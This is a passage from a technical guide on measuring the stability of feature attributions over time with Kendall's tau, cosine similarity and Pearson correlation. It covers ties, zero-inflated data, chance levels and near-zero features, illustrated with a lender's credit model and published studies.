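| Tau-c | −8 / (25 × 2/3) | −0.48 |
| Gamma | −4 / 8 | −0.50 |

Another option is a function such as *corrOrdinal*, which calculates all four.

People have long confused the variants. *Possible Error in Kendall's Tau* (Tigelaar, 2009), a message to SciPy's developers, quotes a colleague who had compared a vector containing ties with itself. One textbook and a commercial statistics program gave 0.67, while another textbook gave 1.0. The colleague thought a vector should correlate perfectly with itself but was inclined to trust the source that gave 0.67. Tau-a and tau-b can produce this disagreement. If two of three features tie and the ranking is compared with itself, tau-a is 2/3 and tau-b is 1.

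In a constant vector, every feature has the same attribution. This might happen if a retrained model gives every applicant the same score, so that every attribution is zero. No pair of features then has an order, so *P* − *Q* is zero whatever the other vector is. Tau-a is 0, but tau-b is undefined, as Urbano and Marrero point out. SciPy's formulas for tau-b and tau-c both become zero divided by zero, and its documentation does not specify what the function returns in this case.

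The lender should therefore check for constant vectors before calling the function, especially when it compares applicants one by one. One applicant's undefined score can make the average over thousands undefined. Silently dropping these applicants can hide a large change in the model, such as no longer using any feature for some people. It is better to report the number of dropped applicants separately from the average.

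### Statistical work on data with many zeros

Statisticians have studied tau on other kinds of data with many zeros. Most insurance customers make no claim in a given year, for example, and many days have no rain. Pimentel, Niewiadomska-Bugaj and Wang (2015), in *Association of zero-inflated continuous variables*, report that the usual estimate of tau is biased on such data and propose a less biased one. *Kendall's tau estimator for bivariate zero-inflated count data* (2022) adapts their method to counts, such as the number of claims.

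The basic idea is to treat the zeros and the positive values separately. The help page for an R package, CRAN's *Monotonic Association on Zero-Inflated Data*, gives a short formula:

$$\tau=p_{11}^2\,t_{11}+2\,(p_{00}\,p_{11}-p_{01}\,p_{10})$$

For attributions, *p*<sub>11</sub> is the share of features that are non-zero at both dates, *p*<sub>00</sub> is the share that are zero at both, *p*<sub>10</sub> is the share that are non-zero only in January, and *p*<sub>01</sub> is the share that are non-zero only in June. *t*<sub>11</sub> is the tau among the features that are non-zero at both dates. A feature that is non-zero at both dates always forms a concordant pair with one that is zero at both, while a feature that drops to zero forms a discordant pair with one that rises from zero. The formula has no term for pairs in which one feature is non-zero at both dates and the other at only one,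 so it is most reliable when the same features are zero in January and June.

In the unchanged ten-feature case, *p*<sub>11</sub> is 0.3, *p*<sub>00</sub> is 0.7 and *t*<sub>11</sub> is 1, so tau is 0.09 + 0.42 = 0.51, the highest value it can reach. If a share *p* of the features is zero at both dates, a share *p*² of the pairs ties, so tau cannot exceed 1 − *p*². Tau-a was slightly higher, at 0.53, because there are only ten features. With 100 features, 30 of them non-zero, tau-a would be 0.51. According to the help page, a vector with zeros may not score 1 even against itself.

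Denuit and Mesfioui (2017) observe that a large probability of zero makes it hard to judge how strong a relationship is. Arends, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Rank-based concordance for zero-inflated data*, conclude that an estimate needs to be accompanied by the range of values it could have taken. They also correct an earlier formula for Spearman's rank correlation on such data, along with the limits that other researchers had derived from it. By their formula, when 70 percent of the values in each vector are zero, Spearman's correlation can only range from −0.27 to 0.66, so switching to it from Kendall's tau would not solve the problem.

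These limits are more useful to the lender than the corrections for bias. Bias is the average error of an estimate made from a sample, and a model's ten features are not a sample from a larger set. The limits still apply because they follow from the number of ties. But they assume that zero is the smallest possible value, which is true of attributions only after the lender has dropped the signs. In a signed vector, the zeros fall between the negative and positive attributions.

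### Where exact zeros come from

If a model built from decision trees never splits on a feature, the exact SHAP algorithm for trees gives that feature zero for every applicant. Training some linear models also sets the weights of weak features to exactly zero. In both cases, the zero correctly shows that the model does not use the feature. Tau-b suits these cases because pairs of features that are unused at both dates drop out of its formula.

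However, the unused features still form pairs with the used ones, and those pairs are nearly always concordant. In the ten-feature case, swapping the top two gives a tau-b of 0.92. Without the seven unused features it is 0.33, since two of the three remaining pairs are concordant and one is discordant. In a model with 100 features, only three of them non-zero, tau-b would be 0.98 even if those three reversed their order. The lender should therefore leave out features that are zero at both dates before calculating tau, and report how many it left out. It should keep any feature that is zero at only one date, because its appearance or disappearance is part of the change.

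Sparse inputs produce many attributions of zero in individual cases. In a model whose inputs are word counts, most words are missing from any one text. If a word is also missing from all the background data, its SHAP value for that text is zero, even if the model uses the word in other texts. Many of these zeros disappear when attributions are averaged into global importance, because a feature's mean absolute attribution is zero only if its attribution is zero in every case. Ties are therefore a bigger problem when the lender compares vectors case by case than when it compares averages.

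Other zeros come from the explanation software. SHAP, for example, selects ten features per case by default. In a model with 30 features, this leaves at least 20 tied at zero, even though the model may use all of them and they may differ in importance. The best solution is to rerun the explanations with the selection turned off. If that isn't possible, tau-a is better than tau-b here, because it gives the average tau over the orders that the omitted features might have had.

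Rounding hides an order in the same way. Suppose June's vector survives only in a report that rounds to one decimal place. Age, tenure and region, at 0.14, 0.06 and 0.12, all become 0.1. The ties remove the discordant pair of tenure and region and two concordant pairs, leaving 6 concordant pairs and 1 discordant pair. Compared with January's unrounded vector, tau-a falls from 0.60 to 0.50 and gamma rises to 0.71, while tau-b and tau-c stay at 0.60. Agresti (1976), in *The Effect of Category Choice on Some Ordinal Measures of Association*, divided a continuous distribution into categories in various ways and found that tau-b was usually more stable than tau-c or gamma. That supports using tau-b on rounded attributions, although Agresti's distribution had no cluster of values at zero.

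Tau-c is poorly suited to comparing attributions. It depends on how many distinct values the vectors contain, which has no particular meaning for a model's features, and it gave identical vectors a score of only 0.64. Gamma is more useful as a second score beside tau-b. If tau-b falls while gamma stays at 1, no pair has reversed its order, and the fall comes entirely from features that started or stopped tying. The lender then needs to check the attributions to see whether important features have dropped to zero or zeros have become tiny values. Storing *P*, *Q*, *T*, *U* and *n* with each score lets a later reader calculate tau-a, tau-b and gamma without the original vectors.

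## Calculating cosine similarity and reading it beside tau

Tau depends only on order, so it falls by the same amount whether debt overtakes income narrowly or by a wide margin. Cosine similarity also depends on the sizes of the attributions. For a January vector *x* and a June vector *y*,

$$\cos\theta=\frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i x_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i y_i^2}}$$

For the lender, the products in the numerator are 0.120 for income, 0.114 for debt, 0.021 for age, and 0.006 each for tenure and region. They add up to 0.267. The vectors' lengths are 0.534 and 0.522, so

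$$\cos\theta=\frac{0.267}{0.534\times 0.522}\approx 0.96$$

Tau for the same two vectors is 0.60. The two scores can differ this much without either being wrong because they have different scales. A cosine of 0.90 corresponds to an angle of about 26 degrees, 0.96 to 16 degrees and 0.99 to 8 degrees. When the angle is small, doubling it makes the gap between the cosine and 1 about four times as large, so small differences between the vectors barely lower the cosine. Cancer researchers have the same difficulty when they use cosine similarity to compare patterns of DNA mutations. The guide *Mutational signatures* warns that a cosine of 0.8 does not imply a high correlation and that even 0.99 does not mean two patterns are the same.

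The lender can also calculate how much each feature contributes to the 0.04 gap between the cosine similarity and 1. The gap, 1 − cos θ, equals half the sum of the squared differences between the two vectors' entries after each vector is divided by its length. Income accounts for 0.015 of the gap, debt for 0.014, region for 0.009, tenure for 0.003 and age for almost nothing. Region lowered the score by less than 0.01 even though its share of the importance more than doubled.

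### Large entries count by their squares

Suppose a model's attributions are (0.90, 0.06, 0.04, 0, 0) in January and (0.90, 0, 0, 0.06, 0.04) in June. Every secondary feature has been replaced. The dot product is 0.81, all from the first feature, and each vector's squared length is 0.8152, so the cosine is 0.99. The first feature has 90 percent of the importance but more than 99 percent of the squared length. Tau is 0 because four pairs keep their order, four swap, and two are tied in one of the months. A lender using this model would give refused applicants the same main reason in both months but entirely different secondary reasons.

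A dominant feature sets a floor under the cosine. If one feature has a share *p* of the importance at both dates, the score cannot fall below

$$\frac{p^2}{p^2+(1-p)^2}$$

however much the other features change. The floor is 0.50 for a feature with half the importance, 0.84 for one with 70 percent and 0.94 for one with 80 percent.

If two features exchange attributions *a* and *b* and nothing else changes, the cosine falls by (*a* − *b*)² divided by the vector's squared length. In the January vector, swapping income and debt lowers the cosine by 0.035, while swapping tenure and region lowers it by 0.009. Either swap lowers tau by 0.2. If income and debt had started at 0.36 and 0.34, swapping them would still have lowered tau by 0.2 but the cosine by only 0.001.

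Such near-equal attributions are common in practice. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) explained the same predictions five times with different background samples. They measured the distance between the vectors, which depends only on the cosine when the vectors have equal length, and checked which three features ranked highest. On a credit dataset, almost no distances exceeded the threshold set by a random baseline, but 10 to 65 percent of comparisons exceeded the threshold for changes in the top three, depending on the model and sampling method. The two thresholds come from different random baselines, so the percentages are not directly comparable. For one neural network, however, even the top feature differed in 43 percent of the pairs of runs when the background rows were drawn at random.

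Researchers have studied dominance most closely in embeddings, the lists of numbers that language models use to represent words and texts. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that one to five entries drove most of the variation in cosine similarity in the later layers of several models. In one layer of BERT, removing a single entry produced scores that explained less than 5 percent of the variation in the original ones. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) reports that nearly every random pair of texts has a cosine close to 1 with GPT-2 embeddings. Removing the dominant directions recovered part of the quality that cosine had lost.

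The lender can do the same by recalculating the cosine without the leading features. In the example with one dominant feature, the score drops from 0.99 to 0. In the lender's own vectors, removing income and debt lowers it from 0.96 to 0.91. The lender should report this second score beside the full one, since the second score misses any change in the leading features.

Some models have no dominant features. In Ozechi's fraud detector, the five largest attributions among 376 features made up only about 18 percent of the total, so no small group of features can determine the cosine similarity. However, vectors this flat can have a high cosine similarity even when they are unrelated.

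### Subtracting the mean first

Pearson's correlation coefficient is the cosine similarity of two vectors after each vector's mean has been subtracted from its entries. The mean share in the lender's vectors is 0.2 at both dates. Subtracting it changes income to 0.20 in January and 0.10 in June, and region to −0.15 and −0.08. Pearson's correlation is 0.86, compared with a cosine similarity of 0.96.

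Egghe and Leydesdorff (2009), in *The relation between Pearson's correlation coefficient r and Salton's cosine measure*, derived the exact link between the two:

$$\cos\theta=\frac{ab}{n}+\frac{\sqrt{(n-a^2)(n-b^2)}}{n}\,r$$

Here *r* is Pearson's correlation, *n* is the number of entries, and *a* and *b* are each vector's sum divided by its length. For the lender, the formula becomes cos θ = 0.72 + 0.28*r*, so two vectors with these values would have a cosine of 0.72 even if they were uncorrelated.

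The figure of 0.72 is specific to these vectors. Egghe and Leydesdorff compared 24 researchers by the papers that cited them, using vectors of 279 ones and zeros, mostly zeros. In their data, a Pearson correlation of zero corresponded to a cosine between 0.07 and 0.22. They prefer cosine for mapping similarities, partly because adding zeros to both vectors does not change it. However, they acknowledge that cosine has no natural cut-off between related and unrelated vectors.

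Pearson's correlation is unstable when a vector's entries are nearly equal. For (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) and (0.33, 0.33, 0.34), the cosine is 0.9997 but Pearson's correlation is −0.5. Wang and Kong (2022), in *Exploiting the Relationship Between Kendall's Rank Correlation and Cosine Similarity*, consider this instability a reason not to substitute Pearson's correlation for tau. But tau-b is also −0.5 here. Both scores depend on the differences between entries, so when those differences are tiny, an error in the third decimal place can reverse either score.

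### The score that unrelated vectors get

The *chance level* is the average score that two unrelated vectors of the same kind would get. For tau it is 0, because any pair of features is as likely to be concordant as discordant. For cosine similarity it is above 0 when no attribution is negative, because every product in the numerator is then zero or positive.

One way to find it is to assign June's five values to the features at random. Each product of a January value and a June value is then equally likely, so the average numerator is the product of the two sums divided by *n*. For the lender, this is 1 × 1/5 = 0.20, and dividing by the product of the vectors' lengths gives 0.72. Egghe and Leydesdorff's formula gives the same number because Pearson's correlation averages zero over all possible assignments.

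The five June values can be assigned to the five features in only 120 ways, so the lender can check them all. The cosine ranges from 0.47, when the largest January values are paired with the smallest June values, to almost 1. Nine of the 120 assignments have a cosine at least as high as the actual June vector's, and 14 of the 120 possible orders have a tau of 0.60 or more. With so few features, neither score is strong evidence that June's vector is related to January's.

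A stricter test keeps income and debt at their June values and shuffles only age, tenure and region. The average cosine is then 0.955, close to the lender's actual score of 0.959. The lender's score therefore gives almost no information about whether those three features have kept their importance.

For vectors with many independent entries, the chance level depends only on the distribution of the values. If both vectors draw their *n* entries from the same distribution, the numerator approaches *n* times the square of the mean, and the product of the lengths approaches *n* times the mean of the squares. The cosine therefore approaches

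$$\frac{(\text{mean})^2}{\text{mean of squares}}$$

| Distribution of attributions | Mean squared | Mean of squares | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0.75 |
| Half-normal (a normal distribution without its signs) | 2/π | 1 | 0.64 |
| Exponential | 1 | 2 | 0.50 |

The more equal the entries are, the higher the chance level, reaching 1 when they are all identical. This fits the advice in *Mutational signatures* that cosine works best on patterns with prominent peaks and less well on flat ones. But peaks don't help if the same feature dominates at every date, because the actual score then stays high whatever happens to the other features, even though the chance level can be low.

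Bergstrom, Barnes and colleagues (2020), in *Generating realistic null hypothesis of cancer mutational landscapes using SigProfilerSimulator*, give 0.75 as the average cosine between two random non-negative vectors, which matches the uniform case. They treated two mutation patterns as the same if their cosine was at least 0.85. Their vectors had 1,536 or more entries, so they put the probability of reaching 0.85 by chance at less than one in a million, even though the average is 0.75. A score of 0.85 would be much weaker evidence of similarity in a model with five features.

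Real attributions rarely follow a textbook distribution, so shuffling the actual values is safer. *Distinct mutational signatures characterize concurrent loss of polymerase proofreading and mismatch repair* shuffled each pattern of 96 mutation types 10,000 times, which preserved the number of small entries, and compared each shuffled pattern with its best match in a catalogue. The lender has only one June vector to match, so it should compare each shuffled vector with that one. Picking the best of many matches would raise the similarity expected by chance.

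### An attention study with a tau of 0.05 and a cosine above 0.7

Some image-recognition networks include an attention module, which multiplies the network's internal features by weights. Many researchers believed that these weights show which features matter most. In *Towards Understanding the Effectiveness of Attention Mechanism*, Ye, He and colleagues (2021) tested this belief by training such a network and using Kendall's tau and cosine similarity to compare its attention weights with importance scores from two other methods, FullGrad and SmoothFullGrad, on 10,000 test images.

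For most images, tau was about 0.05 and cosine similarity was above 0.7. A tau of 0.05 means that, without ties, only 52.5 percent of pairs were in the same order, barely more than chance. Someone who saw only the cosine might miss this and conclude that the weights and the importance scores largely agreed.

Both scores can be accurate because cosine similarity can be high by chance. If attention weights and importance scores have no negative values and are moderately spread out, unrelated vectors would have a cosine of about 0.7. Ye and colleagues interpret both scores as showing weak consistency, which is clearly right for tau and probably right for cosine. However, they do not calculate a chance level, and only shuffling the values for each image would settle whether their interpretation of cosine is right.

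### Wang and Kong's theorem

Wang and Kong propose using cosine similarity instead of tau when training image-recognition networks to give explanations that stay the same when someone makes tiny changes to an image. Researchers usually judge such networks by tau, but training requires a score that changes smoothly, and tau changes in jumps when features swap places. Wang and Kong support their proposal with a theorem.

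Let *Y* be the original attribution vector, with random positive entries, and let *X* and *X′* be two altered versions without negative entries. Assume that a series of steps leads from *X* to *X′*, that each step either swaps two entries or shrinks one, and that no step raises the cosine with *Y*. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[\tau(X,Y)]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}[\tau(X',Y)]$$

where the average is over the vectors *Y* that meet the condition on the cosine. In other words, the version with the higher cosine also has a tau that is at least as high on average.

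The proof treats each step separately. Swapping two entries of *X* lowers the cosine only if they were in the same order as the matching entries of *Y*. The swap makes that pair discordant, and the entries ranked between the two cannot offset this, so tau always falls. Shrinking an entry changes tau only if the entry drops below another one. If the shrinking also lowers the cosine, there is at least a 50% chance that the two matching entries of *Y* were in the same order, so tau falls or stays the same on average, though it may rise in a single case.

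Each assumption limits how far the theorem applies to a lender's vectors. Wang and Kong do not prove that a suitable series of steps exists. In simulations, they found one in at least 80 percent of cases with up to ten features, and they note that the number of possible series grows quickly as features are added. The argument about shrinking assumes that, for any two entries of *Y*, each is equally likely to be the larger, but in a credit model income may be more important than region every year.

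They also compared a fixed vector of 10,000 entries with 1,000 random ones and found that tau tended to rise with cosine. If the random vectors were independent of the fixed one, nearly all the taus would lie between −0.02 and 0.02. The simulation would then show that the two scores rise and fall together among almost unrelated vectors, but not how they relate at the high values typical of comparisons between two dates.

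The average relationship between tau and cosine may not hold for a single pair of vectors, as the lender's example shows. Suppose June's importances had been 0.75 for income, 0.10 for debt, 0.07 for age, 0.05 for tenure and 0.03 for region. The order would be the same as in January, so tau would be 1, but the cosine would be only 0.85. The actual June vector has a higher cosine, 0.96, but a lower tau, 0.60. Using cosine instead of tau would therefore change which June vector counts as closer to January's.

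The theorem is better suited to training, its original purpose, because training averages over many images. Even there, a higher cosine benefited tau unevenly. Wang and Kong added a penalty for low cosine similarity to three training methods and tested each on three sets of images. Tau under attack rose in eight of the nine comparisons and fell in the other, from 0.18 to 0.16. The largest gain was from 0.26 to 0.66, and the smallest was less than 0.01.

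### Ten years of credit-scoring models

Shivogo's credit-scoring study applies both measures to the lender's problem. The data include income, credit score, age, employment status, loan amount and debt-to-income ratio. Shivogo says the dataset was built to mirror real economic and demographic changes, with a simulated recession in 2020 and 2021. The default rate rose from about 15 percent in 2015 to more than 23 percent in 2024.

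Each yearly model used XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, and was trained on all earlier years. The models' ability to rank borrowers by risk was modest but steady, with an AUC of 0.63 to 0.66. (AUC is the probability that a model scores a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter, so random guessing gives 0.5.) Shivogo then calculated global importance for a sample of each year's applicants and compared consecutive years.

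| Measure | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.991 | 0.998 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.758 | 0.912 |
| Overlap of the ten most important features | 0.818 | 1.0 |

The overlap is the number of features in both top tens divided by the number in either, so 0.818 means the two lists shared nine of their ten features. Shivogo concludes that the overall direction of the explanations was stable but the rankings fluctuated. Shivogo calls this "interpretive instability" and uses it to justify new explanation methods.

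The highest and lowest values of tau are consistent with a model with 14 features and no ties, in which 4 and 11 of the 91 feature pairs, respectively, changed order. If the rankings were unrelated, tau would average 0 with a standard deviation of about 0.2. Even the lowest score is nearly four standard deviations above that average, which is too high to be explained by chance. But some of the stability comes from the study design, because the models tested on 2023 and 2024 share eight years of training data and the later one adds only one more year.

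The dominance of a few features affects cosine similarity more. In 2024, the three most important features were loan amount at 0.055, debt-to-income ratio at 0.034 and credit score at 0.023. Suppose there were 11 other features, with importances spread evenly from 0.001 to 0.009. Reversing the order of the five least important ones would give a tau of 0.78 and a cosine of 0.997, both within the ranges that Shivogo reports. Nobody who relied on the main reasons for a decision would notice the change. Even reversing the order of all 11 would lower the cosine only to 0.97.

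Swapping the leading features would have a larger effect. With the 2024 values, swapping loan amount and debt-to-income ratio would lower the cosine to 0.91, and swapping debt-to-income ratio and credit score would lower it to 0.98. The reported cosines never fell below 0.991, which suggests that the main features were stable and that most of the swaps involved minor or nearly equal ones, so "instability" is too strong a word.

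That conclusion depends on the 2024 values being typical. Shivogo also reports that income and employment status gained influence during the downturn while credit score lost some. Those changes could matter to borrowers. They might also explain some of the swaps, but checking that requires the yearly attributions, not just the three scores.

Shivogo tested three ways to make the explanations more stable:

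- Method A adjusts each feature's SHAP values according to how much the feature's distribution has shifted.
- Method B replaces the fixed background data with a sliding window of recent cases.
- Method C trains a simpler model to imitate the SHAP values and uses it to smooth out sharp changes.

Method A had mixed results. Method B improved tau and cosine most consistently, and Method C did about as well but required more computing. The study's conclusion gives a cosine of about 0.995 and a tau of about 0.89 for the stabilised explanations. Both values are within the range for the original explanations, so they do not show how large the improvement was. Shivogo gives a confidence interval for a reduction in disparities between groups of borrowers, but not for the gain in stability.

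Higher scores would not prove that the new explanations were better. Method C is meant to smooth out change, including real changes in the model. Method B updates the background data, which can hide a shift in the applicants. In rerun experiments by Hwang and colleagues, condensing the background data into a few typical cases made SHAP much more consistent between runs. But for a decision tree on credit data, 89 percent of these explanations had a top three that differed from the full-background explanation by more than the chance threshold, compared with 6 percent when the background rows were randomly sampled.

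Shivogo did not run a fidelity test, which could have shown whether the stabilised attributions still reflected the models. In the closest check, lowering borrowers' credit scores by 10 percent raised the predicted probability of default by about 0.05, and raising them by 10 percent lowered it by about 0.035. This shows that the model responds sensibly to credit scores. Shivogo takes it as evidence that the explanations are reliable, but the result would be the same whichever explanation method the lender used.

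Ozechi's fidelity test, which replaces the top-ranked features, would have examined the explanations themselves. When Ozechi also used it to test old explanations on retrained models, the explanations still identified features that mattered but were consistently less faithful than new ones. The same test could compare the three methods with ordinary SHAP, year by year.

### What each combination suggests

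There is no universal threshold for a high score. *XU-RS* (2026), which attributes a language model's uncertainty to the words in its prompt, requires repeated calculations to have a median cosine of at least 0.99, a median rank correlation of at least 0.95, and a median distance between the vectors of at most 10 percent of their length. It describes these thresholds as operational choices, not guarantees. The distance limit already implies a cosine of about 0.995, so the cosine requirement is redundant, but the rank requirement is a separate check. These limits are for calculations that should give the same answer, and would be too strict for comparing two dates if the model or its applicants changed in between.

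For any two dates, the lender should compare the cosine with the chance level obtained by shuffling, compare tau with 0, and then consider the two scores together.

| Cosine | Tau | What probably happened | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The features kept both their relative sizes and their order | Overall size, and signs if the lender dropped them |
| High | Low | Minor or nearly equal features swapped, or a dominant feature hid changes in the rest | The cosine without the leading features |
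| Low | High | The order stayed the same, but importance became more or less concentrated | The leading features' shares at each date |
| Low | Low | Different features now lead, or the vectors do not match | The order of the columns and the explanation settings |

A high cosine with a low tau is the hardest combination to interpret, because it can be harmless or serious. If income and debt swap ranks with importances of 0.36 and 0.34, the model relies on them almost as before. If one dominant feature stays in place while every secondary feature changes, refused applicants get different reasons for their refusal. Recalculating the cosine without the leading features distinguishes the two cases, because the result stays high in the first and falls sharply in the second.

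A low cosine with a high tau is easier to miss because the ranking looks the same. In the alternative June vector, income rises from 40 to 75 percent of the total importance without changing the ranking. A lender that tracked only tau would report perfect stability even though its model had come to depend mostly on one feature.

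## How many near-zero features distort both scores

A *near-zero feature* is one whose attribution is no larger than its estimation error. One such feature hardly matters, but a model with a thousand columns can have hundreds. They can push tau towards zero when nothing important has changed, because tau counts every pair of features equally. Cosine similarity can miss a large total shift spread across small features, because it squares every attribution, which gives small ones little weight.

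### Tau when the small features are in random order

Suppose *k* important features keep their order and stay above *m* others, whose order is random at each date because estimation error decides it. As with ties broken at random, the *m*(*m* − 1)/2 pairs of small features add nothing to *P* − *Q* on average, while all the other pairs are concordant. With *n* = *k* + *m* features in total,

$$\mathbb{E}[\tau]=1-\frac{m(m-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

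With ten important features, the results are:

| Features in total | Pairs of two small features | Expected tau | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 24% | 0.76 | 0.06 |
| 50 | 64% | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 81% | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 98% | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The important features are perfectly stable in every row, but with 1,000 features tau is only about one standard deviation above zero, so two unrelated vectors could easily have produced it. The formula also gives tau-a for two identical vectors with *m* exact zeros.

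Tau is just as misleading when it stays high despite changes among the most important features. If the top ten of 100 features reverse their order while the other 90 keep theirs, only 45 of the 4,950 pairs are discordant, and tau is 0.98. *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023) criticises tau for treating swaps at the top and bottom of a list alike.

If the other 90 features are in random order, reversing the top ten lowers the expected tau only from 0.19 to 0.17. This drop is less than a third of tau's standard deviation, so a lender could not detect the reversal from tau.

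Real features are rarely perfectly stable or completely random. Let *p* be the probability that estimation error reverses the true order of two features at one date. If the errors are independent, the two dates disagree about the pair with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). When the true gap between the features equals the standard error of that gap, the probability of disagreement is 27 percent. Explaining four times as many applicants halves the standard error and cuts that probability to 4 percent. Tau can therefore rise just because the lender explained more applicants.

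*The Attribution Impossibility* gives a formula for the expected number of discordant pairs between two retrained models. The formula treats features within a correlated group as interchangeable and allows for noise between groups. For pairs from different groups, it uses *p* instead of the correct 2*p*(1 − *p*), which makes the value about half what it should be when *p* is small. This may partly explain why the formula predicted only 26.8 discordant pairs for the breast-cancer models, compared with the observed 36.6.

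### When small features keep their order

Features with small importance don't always change places at random. In *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection*, Wu (2026) calculated the monthly global importance of features in a fraud model on synthetic card transactions. With a fixed model, tau between the first month's ranking and any later month's never fell below 0.97. With monthly retraining, the lowest value was 0.71.

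Wu also measured how far the importance shares moved between consecutive months, using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero for identical vectors. The average was 0.012 for the fixed model and 0.037 with retraining. Small monthly movements and a much lower tau could mean that minor features changed order or, because Wu calculated tau against the first month's ranking, that the leading features changed gradually.

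The least important features can be more stable than those in the middle. *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* split features into quarters by importance and compared rankings from different background samples using BLEU, a score based on the short sequences that two lists share. With 500 background cases, the two outer quarters scored 0.59 and 0.74, while the two middle quarters scored 0.39 and 0.51.

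In Ozechi's fraud detector, which has 376 features, the rank correlation between neighbouring periods was about 0.82. If some features kept their order and the rest were ordered randomly, that score would require about 160 stable features if the correlation is Spearman's, or about 220 if it is Kendall's. A calculation that assumed only ten stable features would give a score far below 0.82.

A stable order among features with near-zero importance may be meaningless. *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees* (2020) found that SHAP gave some importance to passengers' ID numbers in a model of who survived the *Titanic*. Tree models can split a feature with many distinct values in many places, which gives it more chances to fit accidental patterns. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) describes a method that reduces this bias by penalising features whose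 importance is unstable, but does not claim to remove it entirely. If an ID number outranks an irrelevant yes-or-no feature at every date, the pair is concordant and raises tau, although neither feature matters.

### Cosine when half the importance moves

Suppose a fraud model has ten main features, each with 0.05 of the total importance, and a separate column for every merchant. In January, 490 merchants share the other half of the importance equally. By June, that half has moved to 490 different merchants. Only the ten main features contribute to the dot product, so

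$$\cos\theta=\frac{10\times0.05^2}{10\times0.05^2+490\times(0.5/490)^2}=\frac{0.0250}{0.0255}\approx0.98$$

Half of the importance has moved, but cosine similarity barely falls. Tau-b is −0.92 because every old merchant has swapped places with every new one. That score is also misleading, since the ten main features are exactly as important as before. A simple way to measure how much importance has moved is to add up the absolute differences between the two vectors of shares and divide by two, which gives 0.5 here.

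Cosine similarity is 0.98 because the moving half of the importance is spread over 490 merchants at each date. With 10 merchants at each date, it would be 0.50, and with 90 it would be 0.90. If the lender combined the January merchants into one feature and the June merchants into another, each feature would hold half the importance at one date and none at the other, and cosine similarity would be 0.09. The same change in the model can therefore score 0.98 or 0.09, depending on how finely the features are divided.

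Small features can matter as a group even when no single one does. For example, each merchant's attribution might be smaller than its estimation error, even if the lender can estimate the merchants' combined importance accurately.

### Adding noise features to a biological model

Irrelevant features can also change the model itself. In *Consistency of Feature Attribution in Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Omics*, Claborne, Flores and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks to distinguish influenza-infected lung cells from uninfected ones. They had 60 samples, with measurements of 138 metabolites (small molecules involved in a cell's chemistry) and 4,896 proteins. A separate branch of the network processed each type of measurement.

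In one study, researchers added between 100 and 4,000 random features to metabolite data and trained ten networks at each level. They compared the SHAP rankings of the original features with the rankings from networks trained without the added noise. They measured agreement with a version of tau that gives more weight to the top of the ranking. The score remained fairly high but fell steadily as they added more noise.

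This fall has a different cause from the one in the formula above. Claborne and colleagues compared only the original features, so pairs of noise features could not lower the score directly. The noise must have changed how the networks used the real measurements, so the lower tau reflected a change in the models themselves. Claborne and colleagues suggest that the networks found accidental patterns in the noise that helped them fit the training data, which is plausible with only 60 samples and thousands of features.

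Resizing the branches did not reliably solve the problem. Claborne and colleagues tried enlarging the metabolite branch and shrinking the protein branch as they added noise. When the protein branch started with layers of 128 units, resizing made the rankings more stable but reduced accuracy on new data. When it started with layers of 512 units, resizing made the rankings less stable.

Some instability came from training alone. Even features with the best average ranks sometimes fell to the middle of the ranking when a network started from different random weights. A single run with added noise would therefore not show how much of any change in the rankings came from the noise.

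### Irrelevant words and attention weights

Researchers have argued about near-zero features most directly in work on language models. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether a network's attention weights on words agree with other measures of importance. These included the gradient, which is how strongly the output responds to a small change in a word, and leave-one-out, which is how much the output changes when the word is removed. On film reviews averaging 179 words, tau between attention and gradients was only about 0.37 for a recurrent network, which reads words in sequence.

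Jain and Wallace acknowledged that many irrelevant words could be lowering tau artificially, but gave two reasons to doubt that this explained their results. First, gradients and leave-one-out agreed with each other much better than either agreed with attention, although the texts contained the same irrelevant words. Second, tau between attention and gradients rose to about 0.65 in a simpler network that processes each word separately.

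These comparisons make it unlikely that irrelevant words explain the whole gap, but they don't show what tau would have been without those words. The first argument also depends on irrelevant words being equally noisy in every comparison. Gradients and leave-one-out both measure how the output responds to changes in the input, so they might order even unimportant words similarly. Jain and Wallace accepted that attention might agree with the other measures on the most important words, but said it would be difficult to choose how many words to include and then compare two lists that contain different words.

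Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, argue that Pearson's correlation is better than Kendall's tau for comparing explanations. They imagine two explanations of the sentence "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great." Both give "great" by far the highest score (1.00 and 0.80). The other six words score from 0.01 to 0.06 in both, but in reverse order. Six word pairs are concordant and 15 discordant, so tau is −0.43, while Pearson's correlation is 0.99. A reader would probably consider the two explanations almost identical.

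Jukić and colleagues also found that Pearson's correlation was usually higher than tau, and they take this as evidence that small differences had unfairly lowered tau. But the two scores have different scales. For normally distributed data, a Pearson correlation of *r* corresponds to a tau of (2/π) arcsin *r*. In one comparison of two explanation methods on short film texts, Pearson's correlation was 0.45 and tau was 0.31, close to the 0.30 that the formula predicts. On full film reviews, Pearson's correlation was 0.59 and tau was 0.29, well below the predicted 0.40. Irrelevant words may explain why tau fell below the prediction, but a higher Pearson correlation alone does not show that they lowered tau.

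### Why noise can look like a large change

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) studied a test that replaces some of a network's weights with random numbers and checks whether its explanations change. Researchers had used the test to rank explanation methods, treating lower similarity between old and new explanations as better. Binder and colleagues proved that a method outputting random noise can get the best possible result.

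Spearman's correlation is the covariance of two sets of ranks divided by the product of their standard deviations. If the covariance cannot be negative, the lowest expected correlation is zero, which is the expected correlation of unrelated random rankings. Such rankings also have an expected tau of zero, so they reach the minimum for tau too if its expected value cannot be negative. If rankings can reverse, scores below zero are possible, but noise still scores much lower than a stable explanation.

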